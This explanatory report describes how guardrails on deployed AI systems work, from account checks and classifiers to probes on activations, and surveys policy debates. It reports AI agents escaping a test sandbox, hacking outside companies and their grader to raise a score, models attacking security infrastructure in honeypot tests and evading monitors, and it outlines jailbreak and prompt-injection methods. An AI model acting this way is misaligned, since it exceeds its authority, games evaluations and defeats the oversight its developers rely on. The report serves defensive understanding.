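# Guardrails on deployed AI systems: what they can and cannot prevent

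## What a guardrail is and whom it is meant to stop

A guardrail is a measure that takes effect when someone uses an AI system and is meant to prevent or limit harm. The term covers refusals that a developer trains into a model, filters on requests and answers, checks on who may use the model, monitoring of accounts, and limits on what an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages) may do. Companies and governments more often use the word "safeguard". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a "protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Read literally, this definition also covers steps that developers take while they build a model, most of which are not guardrails.

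### The path of one request

Suppose a person asks a hosted chatbot, one whose model runs on its developer's computers and which users reach over the internet, for a short program that tests whether a server has a known security flaw. A network administrator would use the program to find machines that need repair, while a criminal would use it to find machines to attack. Knowledge of this kind is called dual use because it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and the chatbot cannot tell from the wording of the request which end this person has in mind.

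Before a user types anything, a developer can check who holds the account, how old that person seems to be and what the account has done before. It can then turn the user away or set tighter limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists identity verification, tiers of access and geographic restrictions among the options in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of risky requests about computer security from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model can add its own checks. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for businesses that build on the company's Claude models, recommends that they consider requiring customers to sign up before using the chatbot. It also invites them to send Anthropic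 a scrambled identifier for each user, which helps the company trace violations more precisely.

Another guardrail is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The model's developer or the business that runs the chatbot writes it. It might confine the chatbot to questions about the company's products, in which case the chatbot should turn down the request for a security program. Because a system prompt doesn't inspect anything, it works only as far as the model follows it, and users do try to talk models out of their instructions. A stricter approach, also on Anthropic's help page, limits users to a fixed set of prompts or the model to a fixed collection of documents.

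The request now goes to a filter, or classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that judges the text and can block it. The classifier may read the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for one kind of harm, and compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. If a classifier detects that someone may be after malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the answer and let the conversation continue, instead of blocking the request.

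If the request passes, the model itself may decline it because of refusal training. In this training, developers show the model examples of good refusals and of answers that help without harm, then reward the kind of answer that human raters, or another AI system with a set of written principles, prefer. A model that has learned this well could help in part, by explaining the flaw and how to repair it without providing code that exploits it. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes a similar limit in the public version of GPT-6 Astra, which reviews code and patches flaws but will not write even a demonstration attack.

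A second filter checks the answer. In some systems it runs while the model is still writing and can cut the answer off partway. It can catch problems that the request filter missed, since a question that looks innocent can produce a dangerous reply.

The last guardrail is review of the logs, hours or weeks afterwards. It happens too late to stop an answer, but it can reveal a pattern. One question about one flaw means little, but questions about forty flaws from the same account, followed by one about hiding traces, would be much more suspicious. Anthropic summarises individual conversations and analyses the summaries for each account, which exposes misuse such as an influence operation whose messages look harmless individually. The company can then warn the user or close the account, and Frontier Model Forum members may escalate severe cases to the police. Engineers also use the logs to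 learn what their filters missed. For privacy reasons, however, users may not want a company to keep and study what they wrote.

The order of the checks differs between products, some checks run at the same time, and many products lack some of them. Products use several guardrails because one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The comparison slightly overstates the protection, because a patient attacker can look for the hole in each slice in turn. The same update cites research in which attacks designed to do this broke through several layers.

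Adding layers also makes it more likely that a guardrail will block a harmless request from an honest administrator, which is called a false positive. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would at first interfere more than the company ultimately wants, and that they might interrupt legitimate work with no direct connection to computer security.

### What happens before anyone types

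Refusal training is a borderline case. Developers carry it out before release, and its results are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Bengio and colleagues therefore class it as a training-stage safeguard. But it has no effect until a request arrives, and it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities. A person who gets past a trained refusal can then use the full capability, just as a person who gets past a filter can, so this report counts refusal training as a guardrail.

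Upstream governance means the rules and decisions that apply before a model is used: what it learns from, how its developer tests and secures it, and whether the developer releases it, and to whom.

Filtering the training data is the clearest contrast with refusal training. A developer removes, say, detailed material on weapons from the text the model will learn from. Where this succeeds, clever prompting can extract much less, but filtering succeeds only in part. Dual use is again an obstacle, since the research on pathogens that could help someone modify a dangerous one also helps a model assist with vaccines. A model can also piece together a dangerous method from harmless sources, and a user can paste the missing material into the conversation. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that it is expensive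 and error-prone on datasets as large as those developers now use.

Testing before release is another example, though it can lead to new guardrails. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company then added two guardrails: new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. In fields such as biological weapons, developers test for uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. An uplift study compares the performance of people given the model with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. A model that recites dangerous facts may give little uplift if a search engine supplies the same facts just as quickly.

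Red-teamers attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. They also attack the guardrails themselves, and the testing continues after release. In a document on its safeguards, Anthropic reports that large-scale red-teaming and later tests showed that its real-time defences "substantially increase the time and skill required" to obtain potentially harmful information. This is a more modest claim than saying that the defences prevent attackers from obtaining it.

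The simplest upstream measure is not to release a model. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and gave it to a dozen partners, then to about 40 more organisations, and that by June 150 had access. The post says a group on the chat service Discord reached the model anyway, by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. If this is right, withholding the model still depended heavily on an access check, which is a guardrail. OpenAI took a middle course with Astra, delaying parts of its development and release, then planning a general release while keeping the most advanced security capabilities for a small group of testers.

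### Four sources of harm

The criminal in the example is the adversary most people imagine, a user who means harm. Such a user may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. Bengio and colleagues list several methods, including writing the request in Morse code, using a language that is rare in the training data, and breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Many leading models now resist most of these, though people continue to find others. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole category. This matters because a serious project, such as making a weapon, raises many questions, and someone whose jailbreak works only once has to start again at the next question. That is presumably why Anthropic offers substantial rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks.

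Resistance to jailbreaks is comparatively easy to measure. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures describe how a model behaves under deliberate attack. They do not measure how often ordinary users obtain harmful help, or any harm that begins with someone other than the user.

In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider can cause harm through an innocent user by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. An AI agent reads the instructions while doing its job and follows them against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, uses the term more broadly and distinguishes these indirect attacks from direct ones, in which users try to override the developer's instructions. Checks on the user's identity and record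 do not help against indirect attacks, because both the user and the request are genuine.

There may also be no human attacker. An AI system can exceed its orders, for example by breaking into a computer it has no permission to touch in order to finish a task. OpenAI treats this as a separate pathway to harm and has tested for it with "honeypots", tempting targets planted in a simulated environment. It gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Both were tested without the protections that surround them in normal use. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI has since amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

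Guardrails against harm from the model itself differ from those against malicious users. They include confining an agent to a closed environment, requiring a person to approve its actions, and using classifiers to monitor its reasoning and actions and stop the agent if necessary. The classifiers depend on the reasoning revealing what the agent plans to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where the company instructed it to.

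Finally, some guardrails are meant to protect the user, whom defences against jailbreaks treat as a possible attacker. A conversation can harm a user even when nobody is attacking the system. When someone in despair talks to a chatbot over many messages, typically no single message reveals the danger, so a filter that judges messages one at a time is likely to miss it. Even when the system does detect the risk, a flat refusal may be a poor response. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond in such conversations, partly so that the model would not simply refuse to engage. For users it knows or predicts to be under 18, OpenAI sets stricter limits on subjects including sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and trains the model not to take part in romantic roleplay.

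### Hosted models and downloaded models

Nearly every guardrail in the path of a request depends on the developer running the model. When the developer of a hosted model learns of a new jailbreak, it can change a filter or system prompt, and the change applies to every user's next request. Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models, and OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new findings. But a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret continues to work until the developer notices it or blocks it by accident.

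Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model. If someone sends the same request for a security program to such a model on a private computer, most of the checks are gone. There is no account, and the computer's owner writes the system prompt, decides whether to install any filters, and keeps or deletes the logs. Only the trained refusal comes with the files, and it is easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens of them, can undo it.

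The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. A hosting site can take down its copy, which hinders casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep it and share it again. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Data filtering has an advantage over refusal training here, because a downloader has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than unlock knowledge it already has. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering is a promising way to make open-weight models harder to misuse. With these models, the developer has to make its main safety decisions before it publishes the files.

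## Three views of how much guardrails can do

People who think guardrails are useful disagree about how much they can do. Some think that guardrails, together with laws against harmful uses of AI, can provide most of the protection needed. Others think guardrails cannot replace governance of how models are developed and released, because they fail too often, cover too few models and cannot prevent harm that occurs before release. A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually whatever developers do, and values guardrails for giving society time to build its own defences. The more guardrails can do, the weaker the case is for laws about how companies build, test and release models.

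### Guardrails and rules on use

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that governments should regulate what people do with AI, as they usually have with other technologies. He notes that no single law dictates how companies build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. Lawmakers also left the internet's basic protocols alone, including those for websites and email, and held people responsible for what they did online. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but it does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in light rules on development.

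Perault writes about legal liability and leaves filters and refusals aside. With guardrails added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nearly all the harm that AI causes happens when someone uses a model.
2. Much of what separates a harmful use from a legitimate one, such as who is asking and what that person does next, becomes visible only at that point.
3. The developer of a hosted model can change a guardrail within days, while a legislature may take years to pass a law.
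4. Limits on development also cost beneficial uses.
5. Therefore guardrails should stop what harm they can, the law should punish those responsible for the rest, and governments should leave development largely alone.

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, by a16z's policy staff, calls regulating AI development "a bank shot", a billiards term for a shot that reaches its target indirectly. It uses fraud as an example. A government that wants less fraud can prosecute fraudsters, or it can require everyone who builds a tool that fraudsters might use to assess that possibility in advance. The staff think the direct approach, prosecution, is more likely to succeed.

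Engineers with no stake in liability support the point about context. McDermid, Jia and Habli observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Research on the most advanced AI models more often examines properties that do not depend on a particular application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

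Defenders need to respond quickly because attackers change their methods. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, expects controlling AI misuse to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, it argues that as models spread, preventing misuse will depend less on whether adversaries can obtain computing power and more on whether defenders can harden and monitor the systems in use. Banks already treat card fraud this way, expecting some of it to succeed and continually adjusting their checks.

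Perault worries most about how limits on development would affect startups. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, but a small one cannot, so heavy rules could leave consumers with fewer products. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), he and two colleagues add that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. They would hold off on such rules until researchers better understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existed before.

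Developers act on a version of this argument whenever they release a powerful model because they trust its guardrails, as OpenAI plans to do with the general release of GPT-6 Astra. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer's safeguards, and its testing of them, determine whether people can use an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of Anthropic who considers its standards woefully inadequate, partly agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, and that the economic and social effects remain.

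This view is weakest where it relies on the law to back up guardrails. Prosecution works best when offenders fear punishment and the damage is small enough to repair. It does little to stop someone who is willing to die while spreading a disease, so in that case nearly everything depends on the guardrail. It is also unclear whom to prosecute when an AI agent breaks into a computer that its user never mentioned.

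In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also asks Congress for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and for a national standard of transparency about AI models. The transparency standard would apply to models regardless of how people use them, so the firm's proposals go beyond rules about use.

### Guardrails and upstream governance

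In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. They were not acting on a customer's request, so the account checks and request filters that protect a product had nothing to inspect.

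A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

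OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. By one rough count, which took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn, almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed it, as did about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. The signatories are a minority, but they include OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei. They see unreleased systems that outsiders cannot examine, though their signatures do not prove that automated research is near.

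By September Amodei wanted more than preparation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because, he says, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The actual incident caused little economic harm.

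The general case for upstream governance has four premises. The least controversial is that guardrails are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Guardrails also cover only some models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain an open-weight model after its release.

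The remaining premises concern the model itself. Some harm occurs while a company is training or testing a model, before the guardrails on the finished product exist. A system that works against its operators could also behave well whenever it detects that it is being checked. One signatory from Google DeepMind said that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. If all four premises are true, someone has to decide before release what to build, how carefully to test it and whether to release it.

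A defender of guardrails can reply that the Hugging Face incident was itself a guardrail failure. A closed testing environment limits what an agent may do, and a better one might have contained the agent. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why a leading developer did not have a better one. Amodei's answer is that companies need more time to build safeguards and to align their models, which means getting the models to pursue the aims their developers intend. Pacing, as he describes it, gives companies that time without stopping training or technical progress. Outside evaluators would then confirm the results.

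Those evaluators would have access similar to that of employees and would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants them to check whether the company follows the safeguard practices it claims to follow. On this account, upstream governance is partly a way to ensure that guardrails exist and work.

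Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world, and trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

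Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that opposes the development of AI far more capable than humans, thinks that better checks would not be enough even with more time. Mowshowitz reproduces his clause-by-clause comments on the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. In them, Soares calls human security measures futile once superintelligent machines begin improving themselves in earnest, and he asks how oversight would solve the problem. He would prefer to respond to the greatest dangers by not building such systems. He argues that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, with some putting the chance of disaster at 2 to 20 per cent and others above 90 per cent, the authorities would close the bridge immediately.

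Others want a prohibition too. *AISN 65*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, reports that more than 50,000 people signed a call by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, to ban the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

Soares's argument is difficult to test because it concerns systems that do not yet exist. The success or failure of a filter against today's jailbreaks does not settle whether humans could contain a superintelligent machine. Amodei disagrees with the conclusion. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether methods that work on present systems will still work on much stronger ones.

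### Guardrails and society's own defences

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The reason, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is that better algorithms and more efficient computing have quickly reduced the cost of developing an AI system with a given capability. Once one company has built a model with a dangerous skill, other developers can build an equivalent for less and less money, so it becomes increasingly hard to make sure that all of them install guardrails.

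Strong guardrails on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay when harmful uses become cheap and common. The institute calls the resulting gap an adaptation buffer, which begins when defenders know of a capability or can see it coming and ends when malicious actors can make practical use of it. Governments and companies can use this period to deploy beneficial applications, strengthen rules and make society more resilient.

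*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding technical safeguards. Toner agrees with them that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom.

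Toner's argument depends on a distinction between the most advanced models at any given time and a fixed level of capability. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a small number of enormous computing clusters. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching it falls every year. She writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

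She asks readers to imagine that the same had happened with nuclear weapons, with a bomb needing less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

So Toner would use the delay to prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models and planning for recovery from a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

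An invented example shows what guardrails contribute to this plan. Suppose forecasters can tell six months in advance that hosted models will be able to help novices attack a power grid, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears eight months after the first hosted one. Defenders have fourteen months if the hosted model's guardrails hold, but only six if attackers can jailbreak it on the day of its release. The plan needs guardrails that last for months, though not forever. Better forecasting helps in either case.

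The buffer may be too short for some of the defences on Toner's list. The UK AI Security Institute, using external data, puts the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but a hospital may not be able to replace its old computers, and a universal flu vaccine would take far longer. Toner acknowledges that she does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to harmful uses of new tools, but none of coping with machines smarter than humans.

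*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Controlling which systems developers build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore presents adaptation as a complement to such controls. A later essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describes adaptation as a backup plan for when a model's safeguards fail or someone deliberately gets around them.

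Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion without relying on falling costs. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that whether an answer is safe usually depends on circumstances the model cannot see. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the recipient to a malicious web page or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and ask the recipient to open a link. Only the content behind the link is malicious, and the criminal need not show it to the model. Because the request is ordinary, the criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, and a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

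Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to other harms. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions during a long project concern general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping. Propagandists could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves. They do allow exceptions, such as sexual material involving children, which they think models should refuse to produce because it is harmful however it is used.

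The two researchers conclude that most defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They would still keep some guardrails. They consider it much easier to review an account's history than to judge a single request, since an analyst can look at hundreds of queries and sometimes at the attack that followed. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, which people who favour rules on use could also support.

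Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who writes on AI law, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. His position is probably the better one, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept exceptions that support it. Changes since 2024 have also weakened parts of their case. They noted that information about making pathogens was easy to find online, but the UK AI Security Institute has since found that non-experts using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. In a phishing attack, an AI agent that chooses the victims, writes the emails and builds the malicious page also has much more evidence of the crime than a chatbot that writes one email. Narayanan and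 Kapoor's argument remains strong where an attacker can divide the work and give each model only a harmless part.

The same two researchers' longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, proposed resilience as one of the main defences against AI risks. They define it as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defend that position with the history of computer security. When worms spread through networks and caused billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have adopted them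 in their own work.

The authors admit that this transition was painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Even so, the authors think strong restrictions on releasing models would be worse, because they burden companies for harm that other people might cause, and governments would have to tighten them repeatedly as powerful models became cheaper. The US government once tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The authors also think a defence that relies on restricting access is brittle, since one breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat it.

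Their own plan has a political weakness, which they acknowledge. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government has a poor record on all three. The time guardrails provide gives no lasting protection unless governments use it to prepare, and people who favour adaptation sometimes write as if society will.

### How people combine the views

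Most participants in this debate hold parts of more than one position, and Anthropic is the clearest example. It releases models to the public with guardrails against misuse, and Amodei believes that good choices by developers can make the risks very small, though never "precisely zero". But he also wants binding law. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing-power threshold for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

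The same essay contains a good argument against regulating too early. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know exactly what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers, so the company supported transparency requirements first. He says the evidence has since become clear enough for stronger rules, and cites the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By November he was also proposing speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

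However, Anthropic does not want to ban models whose guardrails are easy to remove. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his blog that in July 2026 the company said it had never advocated banning open-weight models, while warning that people could misuse AI models for cyber or biological attacks. Mandatory testing could still apply to open-weight models before release.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues for both pacing and adaptation. According to Axios, he said on a podcast after the Hugging Face incident that developers might have to pace AI to give society enough time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.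 Withholding them would be an upstream decision about release and would do nothing about accidents inside a company. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a time because the delay lengthens the buffer.

### The questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much benefit society should give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Much of the rest is about six factual questions.

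The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. One took experts ten minutes, while another, on a model released six months later, took more than seven hours. If the effort required keeps rising, guardrails could stop nearly everyone except the most skilled attackers, which would help both those who rely on guardrails and those who want to gain time. But the average effort matters much less if one skilled attacker can publish a method for everyone else to copy.

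Narayanan and Kapoor think that a model usually lacks the information needed to recognise what a user intends. Identity checks and an account's history supply some of it. Where these are not enough, even a filter that nobody can jailbreak would either let through harmful requests that look innocent or block many honest people to stop them.

Developers have more places to intervene with an AI agent than with a chatbot, because an agent needs permission to open files, spend money or send messages. But an agent can also do damage directly, without a person reading its answer first. Companies can release capable agents without fully trusting them if limits on permissions work reliably. If agents regularly find ways around those limits, there is a stronger case for holding back the most capable ones.

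Defences against malicious users do little to protect a user in despair or to stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. If most serious harm occurs in cases like these, without an attacker, good results on jailbreak tests are a poor reason to avoid upstream rules.

How much guardrails can prevent depends on what share of capable models they cover. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once someone can run a strong model on local hardware, there is no longer any possibility of detecting misuse or enforcing guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists careful selection of the training data and audits with full access to the model, both done before release, among the most important measures for such models. As more people use unguarded models, a ban from one hosted service becomes more likely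 to send a criminal elsewhere than to stop them.

Finally, a count of blocked requests doesn't show whether guardrails reduce harm in the world. Someone refused by one chatbot may try another model or find the answer with a search engine, and the refusal can prevent harm only if they give up. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had reliable evidence of how well developers' monitoring worked, because the developers disclosed so little about it.

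## How input and output filters work and what they cost

Refusal training alone stops few of the jailbreaks that researchers collect. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against a Claude model with refusal training but no filters, and 86 per cent succeeded. When the researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, added one filter for requests and another for answers, fewer than 5 per cent succeeded. The filters also blocked some harmless requests and made the model more expensive to run, and these two drawbacks largely determine how strict a company can make its filters.

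### From written rules to a working filter

This kind of filter starts from a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists in ordinary language what the filter should block and what it should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them on a larger scale. The allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential for limiting needless refusals, presumably because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry would flag chemistry in general.

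A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes the training examples, since a normal model would decline much of this work. It writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. Software makes more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and putting them inside known jailbreaks. The researchers also have a model invent new attacks, some spread over long conversations. They add ordinary harmless exchanges collected from contractors, not from Claude's users. If a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples from it.

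Next they train the filters. Each filter is itself a language model, and it can be smaller and cheaper than the model it protects. For instance, the filters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The request filter reads everything the user has written and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The answer filter has a harder task, because a chatbot displays its answer while still writing it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a set threshold.

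To train the answer filter, the researchers label each complete example 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. For an answer of T tokens, the filter produces T scores, each predicting the label from the tokens so far, and training moves all of them closer to the label. During training, the researchers gradually replace each score with the highest one so far. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third eventually counts as 0.7. This matches how the filter works in use, where one high score ends the answer and a later low score cannot restore it.

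Even an accurate filter is useless if the surrounding software doesn't act on its scores. In one prototype, a programming error let outside testers receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues reduced refusals by greatly expanding the description of harmless content, adjusting the thresholds and varying the training examples more. With the chemical weapons rules, the improved filters refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's broader rules, which also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 per cent.

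The 0.38 per cent figure represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The figure for blocked attacks also needs some caution, because the researchers assembled those attacks in advance, and a fixed set is easier to block than attacks from outside testers who change their approach after each failure.

Anthropic's later tests exposed a weakness in using separate filters for requests and replies. An attacker could ask the model to reply in code words, and a filter that checked only the reply could not decode them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single filter that checks the reply together with the request. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the single filter cost 50 per cent more to run than the pair, so Anthropic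 needed a cheaper way to check most of the traffic.

### Filters that read a model's activations

When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, one list at each of its layers. A probe is a small program that estimates from these numbers whether a conversation is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

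p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activations, w is the weights and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its activations to answer. Only the multiplication and addition are extra. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter built from the 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

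A probe that scores every token can react to a single odd word. Anthropic therefore averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that only a run of suspicious tokens counts as harmful. The training also gives most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. Otherwise, the probe would be penalised for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

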